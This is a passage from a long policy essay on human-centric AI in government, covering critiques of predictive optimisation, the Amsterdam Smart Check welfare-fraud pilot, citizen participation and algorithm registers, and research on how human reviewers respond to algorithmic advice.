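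In the fraud example, the agency could send each travelling family a clear letter and correct each mistake within a day. It would then treat the families well as individuals, but they would still have had no part in deciding whether frequent moves should count as a warning sign. The critique shows that the usual idea of human-centricity leaves out this political autonomy, and its remedy is to rethink the concept. An agency could begin to do so by giving the people affected a say before it adopts a system.

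The last of the five assumptions leads to the objection that putting humans at the centre neglects other species and the environment. Guest quotes a European description of the human-centric approach in which people have "a unique and inalienable moral status". Ryan cites an analysis of 84 sets of AI ethics guidelines, only five of which mentioned sentient creatures, the planet or the environment. He asks whether we need a more human-centred approach to anything, given the harm human self-importance has already done to the climate and other species.

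This argument concerns whether human-centric AI is a good enough goal, and does not show that the goal is out of reach. In most of the decisions discussed here, giving a claimant a fair hearing does not harm animals. Data centres do use electricity and water, and a government can take that into account when it decides whether to buy a system. *A Tale of Two Anthropocentric Abstractions* (2026) separates ontological anthropocentrism, which concerns humanity's place in the world, from normative anthropocentrism, which concerns what we ought to value. It defends a critical form of human-centred ethics for both technology and the environment. Someone can put a claimant's interests ahead of an agency's convenience without believing that only humans matter.

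### The human work behind the software

Guest thinks the phrase "human-centred AI" is redundant because AI cannot be anything else. She defines AI as any relationship in which a machine appears to take over some human thinking, however little. This includes an abacus and a program that applies fixed benefit rules. People are always involved, whether as users, programmers or the low-paid workers who refine a chatbot's answers.

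She therefore asks what the machine does to the human work, and distinguishes three possibilities:

- Enhancement improves a person's abilities, as practice with an abacus improves mental arithmetic.
- Replacement takes over a task without doing much good or harm to anyone's skills. Her example is the alarm clock, which took over from the "knocker-uppers" who used to wake people for work. One of them, Mary Smith, was still waking London dockers with a peashooter in 1931.
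- Displacement erodes people's skills and hides the work that others do to keep the machine running.

The same device can fall into different groups depending on who uses it. A calculator doesn't harm an adult, but a child who relies on one may never learn to add.

British councils use AI minute-taking tools in services for children with special needs. An experienced caseworker who no longer has to write everything down can listen more closely to a mother, and will probably notice if the draft minutes leave out her objection. A new caseworker who has never learned to take notes may not notice the omission. The same product could therefore enhance one employee's work and displace another's.

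Guest herself judges language models more harshly. She classes essay-writing models, image generators and companion chatbots as displacement, and calls all of them harmful. She bases this verdict mainly on selected examples, and it is too sweeping for public services. A claimant who struggles with formal English may not become a better writer by using a chatbot, but it may help her write an appeal that she could not otherwise have sent.

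Guest's argument makes "human-centric" an empty label until someone says what happens to the people involved. She counts some machines as beneficial, so her argument does not show that every system is bad for them. Her three categories are also not enough on their own, because software that made a fraud investigator far more skilled would count as enhancement even if he used his new skills to harass honest claimants.

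### The case against predicting people's futures

The most detailed challenge comes from *Against Predictive Optimization* (Wang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2023), which criticises what it calls predictive optimisation. This means using machine learning to predict an individual's future and then basing a decision about that person on the prediction. COMPAS is an example. The aged-care tool is not, because people wrote its rules, and neither is PredPol, because it made predictions about places. The hypothetical fraud model also falls outside the definition, since it estimates whether a claim is fraudulent now, but much of the criticism still applies to it.

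They illustrate the danger with an imaginary American state that abolishes its minimum driving age. Applicants must instead pass a driving test and satisfy a model that predicts whether they will have an accident in the next year. The state expects 15% fewer accidents among teenagers while licensing 10% more of them. But neighbourhood and wealth are strong predictors, so families move to richer areas to improve their children's scores. Parents cannot plan when to buy a car. Teenagers who fail cannot find out why, and their classmates bully them.

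To find out whether real systems have similar faults, Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and web pages. They found 47 possible examples and studied eight of them for seven flaws. They report some evidence of every flaw in every system. Of the 56 combinations of system and flaw, 22 have concrete evidence and 34 have only partial or circumstantial evidence. The researchers attribute the weaker evidence largely to companies' secrecy and a lack of research. Twelve of the 22 come from the two best-documented systems: COMPAS, and a tool that helps Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, decide which families to investigate for child maltreatment. These two are also the most relevant to government decisions, because most of the other six are commercial products for purposes such as hiring and lending.

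The hardest flaw to repair is that a good prediction may not lead to a good decision. Wang and colleagues found no real case as simple as deciding whether to carry an umbrella, where you only need a forecast because your umbrella has no effect on the rain. Supporters of predictive models compare some policy problems to that decision. A model may correctly predict that a student will drop out of college, but extra tutoring will not help if she is leaving to move to another city. A court's decision can also change the outcome it is trying to predict, and there is evidence that higher bail makes a defendant more likely to reoffend.

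Predictions about people are also less accurate than buyers tend to assume. One study that Wang and colleagues cite found that COMPAS, which had access to 137 pieces of information about a defendant, did no better than people with little or no expertise in criminal justice. A simple formula that used only two did about as well.

A model can also fail when an agency uses it somewhere new. Developers built the Public Safety Assessment, a tool for pretrial decisions, from 1.5 million cases in 300 US jurisdictions. In some places that use it, violent reoffending is less than a tenth as common as in those cases. To see the effect of that difference, suppose a model flags half of the defendants who would commit a violent crime and 10% of those who would not. The table shows the results for 1,000 defendants in two places.

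| | Would commit a violent crime | Correct flags | Mistaken flags | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place A | 100 | 50 | 90 | 36% |
| Place B | 10 | 5 | 99 | 5% |

The model's error rates are the same in both places. A judge in Place B who relied on figures from Place A would think a flagged defendant was about seven times as dangerous as he actually was.

Vendors also promise fairness and efficiency. No technical adjustment can remove the conflict between standards of fairness that COMPAS illustrated. Giving people a proper way to challenge mistakes reduces efficiency, because the agency must explain the model, let them check their data and employ staff to hear appeals. Wang and colleagues judged that none of the eight systems they examined gave people an adequate way to challenge mistakes. Predictions can also reward the wrong behaviour. US officials once considered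 giving donated kidneys to the patients predicted to live longest after a transplant. This would have given people with kidney disease less reason to look after their kidneys, because those whose kidneys failed at a younger age would have had a better chance of a transplant. This was one reason for rejecting the plan.

Wang and colleagues argue that the public has accepted predictive optimisation systems because their developers promised accuracy, fairness and efficiency, so a system that breaks those promises exceeds the authority people gave it. Since the flaws are so widespread, they argue, we should presume that such a system is illegitimate until its developer shows otherwise. At present, critics usually have to prove harm after an agency has started using one. In the abstract of the published version (2024), Wang and colleagues say more cautiously that predictive optimisation fails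 "on its own terms".

The cautious wording is easier to defend. Keeping a promise is a weak test of legitimacy, and a vendor could pass it by promising less. The presumption also leaves room for exceptions. Wang and colleagues demand the strongest justification when a government uses the system, when people cannot avoid it, and when its decisions impose serious burdens. They accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative, including shutting it down, would cause other serious harm. They give good reasons to think human-centric prediction is unlikely while agencies can buy a model first and justify it later, but they do not show that it is impossible.

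Defenders of prediction can reply that the alternatives are worse. Narayanan, one of Wang's co-authors, describes a 2018 simulation by Kleinberg and colleagues that compared judges' pretrial decisions with decisions based on an algorithm. The algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or jailed up to 41.9% fewer people without increasing crime. It could also have reduced racial disparities while doing so. If real courts could come close to these results, thousands of people would avoid jail, and rejecting the change as not human-centric would be strange.

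Narayanan objects that the simulation leaves open how dangerous someone must be before a court may detain him. The legal scholars Megan Stevenson and Sandra Mayson asked people to choose between being the victim of certain crimes and spending various lengths of time in jail. They concluded that even a short detention does so much harm that only an extremely high risk of serious crime could justify it, and that no existing tool can identify people who pose such a risk. This seems right as a criticism of pretrial detention, but judges probably can't identify those people either, so the argument supports jailing far fewer defendants whether a judge or a tool makes the prediction.

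### Redesigning the agency

Some of the alternatives need no prediction. Wang and colleagues suggest that a college could at least be honest about how little anyone can predict by holding a lottery among all applicants who meet a minimum standard, though they do not recommend lotteries for bail. An agency could also return to simple published categories, such as age or income, or help defendants get to court instead of predicting who will fail to appear. Narayanan points to research showing that, under certain conditions, a welfare programme does more good if it spends money on helping more people rather than on a model that picks out the neediest.

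Agencies can also make prediction more useful by estimating whom an intervention would help. A college could estimate which students would benefit from tutoring, instead of which students will leave. This requires evidence about cause and effect. An agency may need to run experiments to get that evidence, and may have to wait years for the results. Wang's team did not object to the use of statistics in government, and all four members contributed to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), which Narayanan recommends as an overview of such methods.

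Narayanan wants to redesign the whole "algorithmic bureaucracy", meaning the officials, rules and appeals as well as the software. He starts from a 1959 paper by the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who observed that administrators rarely agree on their goals before they choose a policy. They compare a few practical options and settle on one, and often discover what they value only by choosing. A predictive model does not allow this, because someone has to set its goal in advance. If officials leave that to the developers, the developers may pick whatever is easiest to calculate. Narayanan thinks something similar has happened with organ transplants, where algorithms have prioritised maximising the benefit from each organ over other ideas of who deserves one, with little public awareness or debate.

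Having to state a goal could also benefit the public, provided the agency publishes the goal and can revise it after seeing the results. Before using the hypothetical fraud-detection system, the agency would have to tell voters that it was willing to suspect about three honest people for every fraudster it found. Caseworkers who relied on their own suspicions may have had a worse ratio, but nobody asked them to estimate it.

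## How are people given a say in the design and adoption of public AI systems?

If an agency publishes the goal of its system, such as how many honest people it will suspend for each fraudster it catches, the public can object. Whether objecting changes anything depends on when people can do it and what power they have. Software designers have long had a method for consulting their users. Some governments also have advisory councils, public registers of algorithms, and elected bodies that can refuse to approve a system.

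### Who counts as the user?

ISO 9241-210, the international standard for human-centred design, describes a cycle in which designers study who will use a product, for what tasks and in what setting. They then state what those users need, build something to meet those needs, and test it with users. If it falls short, they return to whichever step went wrong and revise.

A team using this cycle to design the minute-taking tools in British councils would sit in on meetings about children with special needs. It might learn that the minutes must record every objection a parent raises, and make that a requirement. It would then build the tool, ask caseworkers to try it on recorded meetings, count the objections it missed and fix the software.

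The mother has the most to lose if an objection is missed, but she is not the tool's user, so the team could complete every step without meeting her. Customers who dislike a product can buy another one, and the seller notices, but she cannot take her child's case to a different council unless she moves house. A tool that saves caseworkers an hour a day may therefore look like a success even if it serves her badly.

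### What caseworkers needed from a score

Even the officials who use a system may have little say in it. *A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) reports on eight months at a child-welfare agency in the American Midwest that serves about 900 families. The researchers attended 55 meetings and held 20 interviews.

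The state requires caseworkers to complete the CANS assessment, which is closer to a points system than to a model trained on past cases. Caseworkers rate a child's behaviour over the previous 30 days, and the algorithm recommends a level of foster care. The state later began using the same scores to set foster parents' pay, paying more for children with greater mental health needs. Caseworkers repeat the assessment every six months, so foster parents who help a child recover can lose income. A pay dispute might end the placement and make the child move again, so caseworkers raised the scores until the algorithm produced an acceptable rate. Seventeen of the 20 interviewees knew CANS as the "rate-setting tool".

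The caseworkers wanted to consider things CANS left out, such as trauma from years earlier, the people around the child and a foster parent's empathy. They also wanted to decide which facts mattered most in each case. They found that 7ei, a tool the agency had developed itself, let them do more of this. A team scores the child and the caregivers in seven areas, including relationships and emotional regulation, and uses the scores to plan next steps and track progress. Managers refused to combine the scores into one number because they thought staff would be more likely to manipulate it.

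The comparison is biased in favor of 7ei because nobody's income depended on it. If the state had used it to set pay, caseworkers might have inflated those scores too. Some readers will also doubt that a structured team discussion counts as an algorithm. The caseworkers' preference is still informative, because they wanted help thinking about a family and the state had given them a formula instead.

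Saxena and colleagues observed and interviewed professionals, whose needs may differ from those of parents. In later work on caseworkers' notes, summarised in *Designing Human-Centered Algorithms for the Public Sector* (2023), Saxena found that the child-welfare system itself creates risks for families. Caseworkers watch parents too closely, and parents have little influence over decisions. A risk score calculated from a parent's record does not measure either problem. The dangers to a child also rise and fall during a case, so a score from any single day can be misleading.

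*Are We Asking the Right Questions?* (Haque, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) describes earlier design workshops with social workers and with parents whom child-welfare agencies had investigated. Both groups had serious concerns about predictive models and wanted to address the problems that had led agencies to use them, so parents may not want a better predictive score.

Haque and colleagues found a similar difference in their own study of crime mapping in Milwaukee in 2019. They asked 39 residents, 14 technical experts and seven police officers to use a program that marked crime hotspots on a map of the city. Participants could change its settings, including how far the effect of each recorded crime spread on the map. The officers often accepted the first map they saw, while residents and technical experts were more inclined to change the settings and make new maps. Residents learned that the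 hotspots were estimates that depended on the settings, and they questioned the program's purpose. Officers suggested ways to make the program fit their work, which depends on district boundaries and links between crimes.

Seven officers are too few to show how police generally behave. Still, it makes sense that people who have to use a tool suggest improvements to it, while those affected by its results ask why it exists. An agency that consults only its own staff is likely to make its planned system more convenient without reconsidering whether the system is needed.

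### From comment to veto

In 1969 Sherry Arnstein described citizen participation as a ladder. On the lowest rungs, officials educate or manipulate people into supporting a decision. On the middle rungs, they consult people but give little weight to the answers. Citizens share or control the decision only on the highest rungs. Maas and Moreno Inglés (2024), in *Beyond Participatory AI*, apply the ladder to AI and argue that real control would require, for instance, being able to refuse a system altogether. People who take part in AI design often lack that option.

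The table adapts this idea to the hypothetical fraud model that wrongly flags half of all honest travelling families.

| Degree of participation | What the families may do | What they can change |
|---|---|---|
| Information | Read about the model | Nothing directly, though they can campaign against it |
| Consultation | Comment on the plans | Whatever the agency agrees to change, such as its use of address history |
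| Partnership | Share the decision with the agency | The model's design and limits, by negotiation |
| Veto | Refuse the model | Whether the agency uses it, but not what the agency does instead |
| Control | Make the decision themselves | The goal, the method and whether to use a model at all |

A veto also makes consultation more effective, because an agency that could lose its system has a strong reason to answer comments. But if claimants alone could block any form of fraud detection, they would control public money. Claimants would have to rely on the agency's goodwill if only the agency could stop the system.

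### Amsterdam tries to build a fair fraud model

Caseworkers in Amsterdam read every new application for welfare and send suspicious ones to investigators, who can demand bank records and sometimes visit homes unannounced. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a predictive model that would eventually replace caseworkers in choosing whom to investigate. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of their cases. It estimated that the model would save €2.4 million a year and spare up to 125 people from debt collection.

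After the national government wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of childcare benefit fraud, Amsterdam took unusual care to avoid a similar scandal. It chose a type of model whose scores people can trace to particular facts about an applicant. The finished version used 15 such facts, including assets, earlier benefit claims and the number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality and postcode. The city carried out data-protection and human-rights assessments, tested for bias and hired the consulting firm Deloitte, which approved the project.

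Smart Check could not refuse a claim. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public Algorithm Register entry for the system, one official would check whether a flagged claim needed investigation, a second would investigate it and a third would decide it. Staff also received training and instructions meant to reduce automation bias.

In autumn 2021 the project team presented its plan to the Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 people that included benefit recipients and their advocates. Two more meetings did not persuade the council, and in March 2022 it advised the city to stop. Open Research Amsterdam, a website that documents the city's research, lists three objections: that treating year of birth as a sign of fraud was discriminatory, that processing so much personal data was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, and that the city was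 using algorithms on its citizens without transparency or democratic control.

The team removed age and some other variables from the model, then continued the project. In Arnstein's terms this was consultation, because benefit recipients could influence which variables the model used but not whether the city used a model.

### Which errors should be equal?

The city trained Smart Check on 3,400 past investigations. If caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could repeat those mistakes. In 2022 the team ran the first version on recent applications, and experts checked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens.

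That figure depends on how one counts. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives these results for the first model:

| Applicants wrongly flagged, as a share of | Dutch | Not Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone in the group who applied | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Those in the group who did not need investigating | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Those in the group whom the model flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

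Non-Dutch applicants did worse on the first two measures, but a flag was more often a mistake when the applicant was Dutch. The dispute over COMPAS involved the same kind of conflict. The city decided to equalise the share of all applicants who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread needless investigations evenly across groups. An honest applicant might reasonably care more about the second measure, which gives her own chance of being investigated for nothing. Elisabeth IJmker, an elected city councillor, later said that questions such as "What is bias?" were matters for politics or ethics, which "you cannot put into a checkbox".

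The team corrected the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. Among people who had needed investigating, the team gave more weight to those with a Western nationality and less to those with a non-Western one. Among people who had not needed investigating, it did the opposite. After retraining, the two nationality groups had almost the same share of mistaken flags. In internal tests, the model was also 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

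The model was already more likely to flag full-time parents by mistake than other applicants, and Lighthouse Reports found that the correction widened this gap. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, warned that equal results for migrants as a whole could hide unfair treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in particular neighbourhoods. Each further correction would leave smaller groups of cases to check.

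### The pilot and its end

In 2023 the city used Smart Check on nearly 1,600 real applications. The bias returned in the opposite direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch applicants to be wrongly flagged, and women were 22% more likely than men. The model also led to more investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

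Lighthouse Reports suggests that the cut-off score was too low. More than half of the cases used for training had needed investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people. The city could have raised the cut-off, but the reversed bias is harder to explain.

The city's own evaluation was more favorable. Open Research Amsterdam reports that the model appeared to work better than the old method and made fewer mistaken flags, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. This is hard to reconcile with the journalists' findings. According to Lighthouse Reports, the model replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no human judgments of the same applications for comparison. The journalists' evidence is also limited, because privacy law required them to let city staff run their tests, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its earlier results.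 By both accounts, the city could not show that Smart Check did not discriminate.

In early November 2023 de Zwart advised the city to end the project, arguing that it carried an unavoidable risk of automating unequal treatment and that the city had not shown enough benefit to justify the risk. The project team wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the elected official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project. He said afterwards that he would have found a heavily biased algorithm very difficult to justify, and that other parties would rightly have criticised him. City councillors agreed the following April. By then the project had cost an estimated €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

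The Participation Council warned about discrimination 20 months before the project ended, but the project stopped only when there were measured results and a politician who would have to answer for them. Members of the elected city council first heard about Smart Check in March 2023, the month the city had planned to start the pilot. IJmker felt that the council was "being informed" and not asked to vote.

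Stopping the model did not make the process fair. The city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, and it has postponed a promised report on human bias several times. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on Smart Check, considers this a decision in favour of a biased process. Anke van der Vliet of the Participation Council agrees that the old process discriminated, but she and other advocates had wanted the city to work on different problems, such as benefits that lag behind the cost of living. De Zwart asked why the city did not build an algorithm to find people entitled to welfare who had not applied. To get ideas like these considered, the council would have needed a say before the city chose the project.

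### Approval before use

Green doubts that human reviewers can reliably catch a system's mistakes. He proposes two-stage institutional oversight, in which an agency must justify a system in public and obtain approval before using it.

In the first stage, the agency must write a report showing that the system does not belong to a category that should be banned. Many critics would put police facial recognition in such a category. The agency must then consider how much discretion the decision requires and how trustworthy the algorithm is. An algorithm can do most of the work if it is trustworthy and the decision needs little discretion. People should decide alone if the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy. In the remaining cases, people should make the decision unless research shows that the algorithm improves it.

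If officials are to work with the algorithm, the agency also needs evidence of how well the two work together. Green recommends laboratory experiments, first with members of the public, because those are quick and cheap, and then with the officials who would use the system. The report must also describe how the agency will monitor officials' use of the system after adoption.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body reviews the report and decides. Green's local model is a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, which requires city departments to publish a report on any surveillance technology they want to use. The City Council discusses it at an open meeting before voting to approve or reject it. For state and federal agencies, he would extend the American notice-and-comment procedure, in which an agency publishes a proposed rule, invites comments and explains how its final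 rule takes them into account. Courts often check whether it has done so. The procedure gives comments more force than an ordinary consultation does, but the agency still decides.

Amsterdam had done much of the first stage's work, though its elected council did not vote before the pilot. If it had voted, a careful council might well have approved Smart Check, because in spring 2023 the team could have shown councillors test results in which the model was more accurate than caseworkers and treated Western and non-Western nationals almost equally. The faults became visible only when the city scored real applicants, so a single vote before adoption is not enough. Councillors could approve a limited pilot, set in advance the largest acceptable gap between groups, and vote again once they have the results.

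An early vote would still have been useful, because the Participation Council mainly objected that the project was disproportionate, and councillors could have debated that before there were test results. Green adds that the public should ideally take part even earlier, when an agency is deciding which uses of algorithms are worth exploring.

### What a register can change

Algorithm registers require much less. The Dutch register is a website where public bodies describe the systems they use or are developing. Amsterdam submitted Smart Check in spring 2023, so residents could learn what data it used and how officials would check its output. The entry, last changed in September 2025, marks the system as out of use but still lists its supposed advantages, including more equal treatment than the old process. It omits the pilot's results and the city's reasons for ending the project, so a resident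 who relied on it might think the project had succeeded.

Another entry, Algorithm Register's *Social Domain*, covers software that helps staff in about 80 municipalities decide benefit applications. The field for an impact assessment is empty, and residents cannot tell whether an assessment was never done or just not recorded.

A register helps people find out that a system exists, but someone else must then have the power to act on what they find. Amsterdam's wider disclosure was more informative because the city gave journalists its code and documents and ran their tests on data it could not release. The journalists discovered that the Smart Check pilot had wrongly flagged applicants with children more often, which the city had not checked. They published this in June 2025, too late to influence the decision on Smart Check. The city had already learned enough to change its policy. "We're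 not going to do that anymore", Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser, said in March 2025 of using AI to evaluate applicants.

More recently, elected politicians in Australia changed an aged-care tool, or at least won a promise of change, but by then it had been setting older people's funding for eight months. Amsterdam stopped its model before it had scored 2,000 people, which is a strong argument for small pilots after which the government could realistically decide not to adopt the system.

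### Cover for decisions already made

Consultation can make a project look more legitimate without giving anyone influence over it, which critics call participation-washing. In *“Democratizing AI” and the Concern of Algorithmic Injustice*, Lin warns of a related "democracy washing", in which a vague promise to democratise AI discourages people from examining what an agency or company is really doing.

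Open Research Amsterdam says citizen participation played "a crucial role" in the development of Smart Check. This is true of the variables, but the description gives little weight to the advice to stop. The Participation Council protected itself by withdrawing from the project, so the city could not claim its support. The city's participation guidelines, also published by Open Research Amsterdam, acknowledge that a decision may go against what citizens say, and ask staff to explain their choices clearly and honestly. Agencies could go further by stating at the start which choices are open and publishing critical advice next to their reply.

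Low participation is harder to fix. About 35,000 people in Amsterdam received welfare at the end of 2024, more than 2,300 for each seat on the council that the city discontinued that year. People who are ill, work irregular hours or look after small children are less likely to have time for meetings. Himmelreich (2022) argues in *Against “Democratizing AI”* that broad participation consumes so many resources that it creates injustices of its own. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that broad participation is expensive, and would involve representative groups instead of everybody.

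How much this matters depends on the group's power. The argument against using year of birth would be no better if 15,000 people had made it instead of 15. But 15 unelected people would have a weak claim to veto a policy that affects every claimant and taxpayer in the city.

Himmelreich also argues that calls for more participation are redundant with existing institutions and poorly grounded. As Maas and Moreno Inglés describe his argument, an activity needs democratic approval if, for example, it coerces people, and AI is coercive only in areas that were already coercive, such as public administration. They reply that AI is itself coercive because nobody in a digital society can opt out of it. Whoever is right, a benefits agency's decisions need democratic authority with or without AI, because the agency already exercises the state's power over people who cannot go elsewhere.

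The objection about redundancy is stronger, since Amsterdam already had an elected council, but that council could not use its authority over a project it had not heard of. Himmelreich himself recommends making administrative and executive decisions more democratic instead of widening direct participation, and a vote by an elected body before adoption seems to fit that recommendation. Lin likewise leaves room for democratic governance of AI, saying that his criticism applies to only one form of it. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) describe eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions but accept that democratising AI may have real drawbacks.

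Most elected councillors have never had an investigator go through their bank records, and a majority can approve a system whose burdens fall on a small group, such as the travelling families. Advisory councils can partly make up for this, because people who live on welfare can tell councillors what an investigation is like and which honest habits will look suspicious. If a rule had sent such advice directly to the elected council, Amsterdam's councillors would have received the Participation Council's letter in March 2022, a year before they learned that Smart Check existed.

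## Does a human reviewer keep control of the decision?

An official was to check every application that Amsterdam's Smart Check flagged, although the city's elected councillors did not vote on the system before its pilot. Governments in many countries rely on this kind of human oversight, in which a person reviews an individual algorithmic output and can reject it. They hope to combine a machine's consistency with a person's judgment.

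Green collected 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms, including laws, official guidance, court rulings and vendors' manuals. He found three approaches:

- Twenty policies, all of them laws or bills, restrict decisions made solely by automated means.
- Fourteen stress discretion, so that the algorithm advises and an official remains free to disagree. They include all ten documents in the collection about American risk scores in criminal justice and child protection.
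- Seven require "meaningful" human input, because a reviewer who approves everything adds nothing. None of them defines the word precisely. Together they suggest that reviewers must be able to disagree with the system, understand how it works and weigh all the other relevant evidence.

Green argues that people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the promise of a human check makes flawed systems look safe, so agencies adopt them and then blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

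Restrictions on solely automated decisions are the easiest approach to criticise. They do not affect a system like COMPAS, because a judge already makes the final decision. An agency can also avoid them by having an official click "approve". Whether the other two approaches work depends on how people respond to a machine's recommendations.

### Trusting the system too much

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice with too little independent checking. It can lead a caseworker to act on bad advice, for example by suspending a claimant because of a fraud flag even though payslips in the file explain her income. It can also lead a caseworker to overlook obvious fraud because the system did not flag it. Reviewing flagged claims can prevent only the first kind of error, so it would not catch the 400 fraudulent claims that the hypothetical fraud model missed.

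Green cites research on London police officers who used live facial recognition and judged three times as many of its matches correct as actually were. The EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a report by the EU's data protection supervisor, describes a tool that police in Durham, England, used to predict reoffending. Officers made the final decisions but frequently followed the tool. That alone does not show bias, since they may have agreed with it for good reasons.

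A medical experiment is more informative because the researchers knew which AI suggestions were wrong. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. According to the EDPS, even experienced radiologists were significantly less accurate when the suggestions were wrong. Green reports that training reduces automation bias but does not eliminate it.

He also points to an old irony of automation, in which an agency buys a system because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to find its mistakes. This is hard, but staff can sometimes do it when they have information the model lacks. For example, a caseworker who predicts fraud less accurately than the model may still notice that a payroll record belongs to someone else with the same name.

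### Discriminatory advice with a warning attached

European Commission researchers Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues tested whether human reviewers would stop an AI system from discriminating. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* describes their online experiment with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who were not making government decisions.

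To train predictive models, the researchers first asked 528 other people to add up numbers and to decide how much of a loan to repay. Each professional then chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs and earned money according to how well one of the chosen applicants had performed. One group decided alone, another had advice from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality, and a third had advice from a "generic" model that used both and strongly favoured men. The researchers told the third group that relying on the model might lead them to discriminate.

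The professionals followed the discriminatory model as readily as the fair one, despite the warning and their freedom to refuse the advice. Without AI, they had somewhat favoured women. This preference disappeared among those with the fair model, while those with the discriminatory model favoured men.

Reviewers can pass on a system's prejudice even when they distrust it. When a model gave one applicant a clearly better grade, these people still chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely above chance. Most would have earned more by always following the advice. Gaudeul and colleagues therefore describe the behaviour as algorithm aversion, a reluctance to use a machine's advice, rather than automation bias, a tendency to defer to it.

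The results of Gaudeul and colleagues suggest that reviewers kept their own biases and also adopted some of the discriminatory model's. Personal preferences influenced participants' choices by about the same amount with either model or with none. This fits poorly with the paper's conclusion that participants followed the discriminatory model more often when its recommendations matched their preferences.

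### Following advice that fits a stereotype

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc looked for a more specific problem in public decisions called selective adherence, which means following advice when it fits a stereotype. Participants judged teachers using a performance prediction that conflicted with other evidence. The researchers told some participants that the prediction came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert.

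Participants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than to follow the expert, so the experiment found no automation bias. A second experiment gave the same result, but participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. Whether the prediction came from a machine or a person made no significant difference. A later experiment with Dutch civil servants, conducted soon after the childcare benefits scandal, did not find this pattern. The scandal may have made officials more alert to discrimination, so these results don't establish whether officials generally share the bias.

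The fraud example shows why selective adherence would matter. The model wrongly flagged 1,000 honest claimants from travelling families and 3,900 others. Suppose reviewers clear 60% of these 4,900 people overall, but a stereotype about travellers leads them to clear only 300 of the 1,000 from travelling families, compared with 2,640 of the 3,900 others.

| Honest claimants | Wrongly flagged by the model | Still flagged after review | Share of the group still flagged |
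|---|---|---|---|
| Travelling families (2,000) | 1,000 | 700 | 35% |
| Everyone else (96,000) | 3,900 | 1,260 | 1.3% |
| All (98,000) | 4,900 | 1,960 | 2% |

Review has removed most of the mistakes and helped both groups, so an agency that reported only the total would describe it as a success. But an honest traveller was about 12 times as likely as anyone else to face a mistaken flag before the review, and about 27 times as likely afterwards.

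### Judges who overrule the score

Judges do not seem to defer much to risk scores. *Man and Machine* (Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, 2026) reviews research on criminal courts, most of it American, including the first randomised field trial of risk scores with judges, which had a sample of 1,891. In randomly chosen cases, the judge received a recommendation from the Public Safety Assessment, a pretrial tool built from records in 300 jurisdictions. Judges followed the recommendation 70% of the time, but receiving it did not significantly change how often they treated safe defendants as dangerous or dangerous ones as safe.

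In a separate analysis that Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe, the tool's recommendations misclassified more defendants than judges did on their own, mainly because it recommended cash bail too often. Judges might therefore have made worse decisions if they had followed the tool more often.

But other studies cited by Green found that judges in several jurisdictions frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, and treated Black defendants more harshly than White defendants with the same score. After Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing, judges departed from its advice in ways that led to longer sentences for Black offenders. The advice also had less influence over time, the opposite of what we would expect if judges were becoming dependent on it.

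A study of 62 judges suggests that the quality of overrides depends on how well judges use information that the algorithm lacks. Both the judges who outperformed the algorithm and those who did worse had such information. Those who outperformed it were significantly less likely than the others to release defendants who were charged with violence against an adult or whose cases had aggravating circumstances. Those who did worse were more likely to jail people with an out-of-state address, which is a weak predictor of how a defendant will behave.

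Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that the evidence does not suggest over-reliance in courts. Green's account of automation bias is therefore too general, but the evidence on judges gives only limited support to the hope that human review will reliably improve decisions.

### Why the number of overrides says little

According to Green, some official guidance warns that if reviewers agree with an algorithm too often, the decisions should count as solely automated. An agency would be mistaken to respond by setting a target for disagreement.

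Suppose the benefit agency compares two teams, each reviewing the same 6,500 fraud flags. Both clear 60% of the 4,900 honest claimants. The careful team also wrongly clears 10% of the 1,600 fraudulent ones, while the careless team wrongly clears 60% of them.

| | Flags rejected | Honest people still flagged | Fraudulent claims still flagged | Share of remaining flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
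| No review | 0 | 4,900 | 1,600 | 25% |
| Careful team | 3,100 | 1,960 | 1,440 | 42% |
| Careless team | 3,900 | 1,960 | 640 | 25% |

The careless team overrides the system more often, but the agency could get the same result by discarding 60% of flags at random. To distinguish the teams, the agency must check which overrides were correct.

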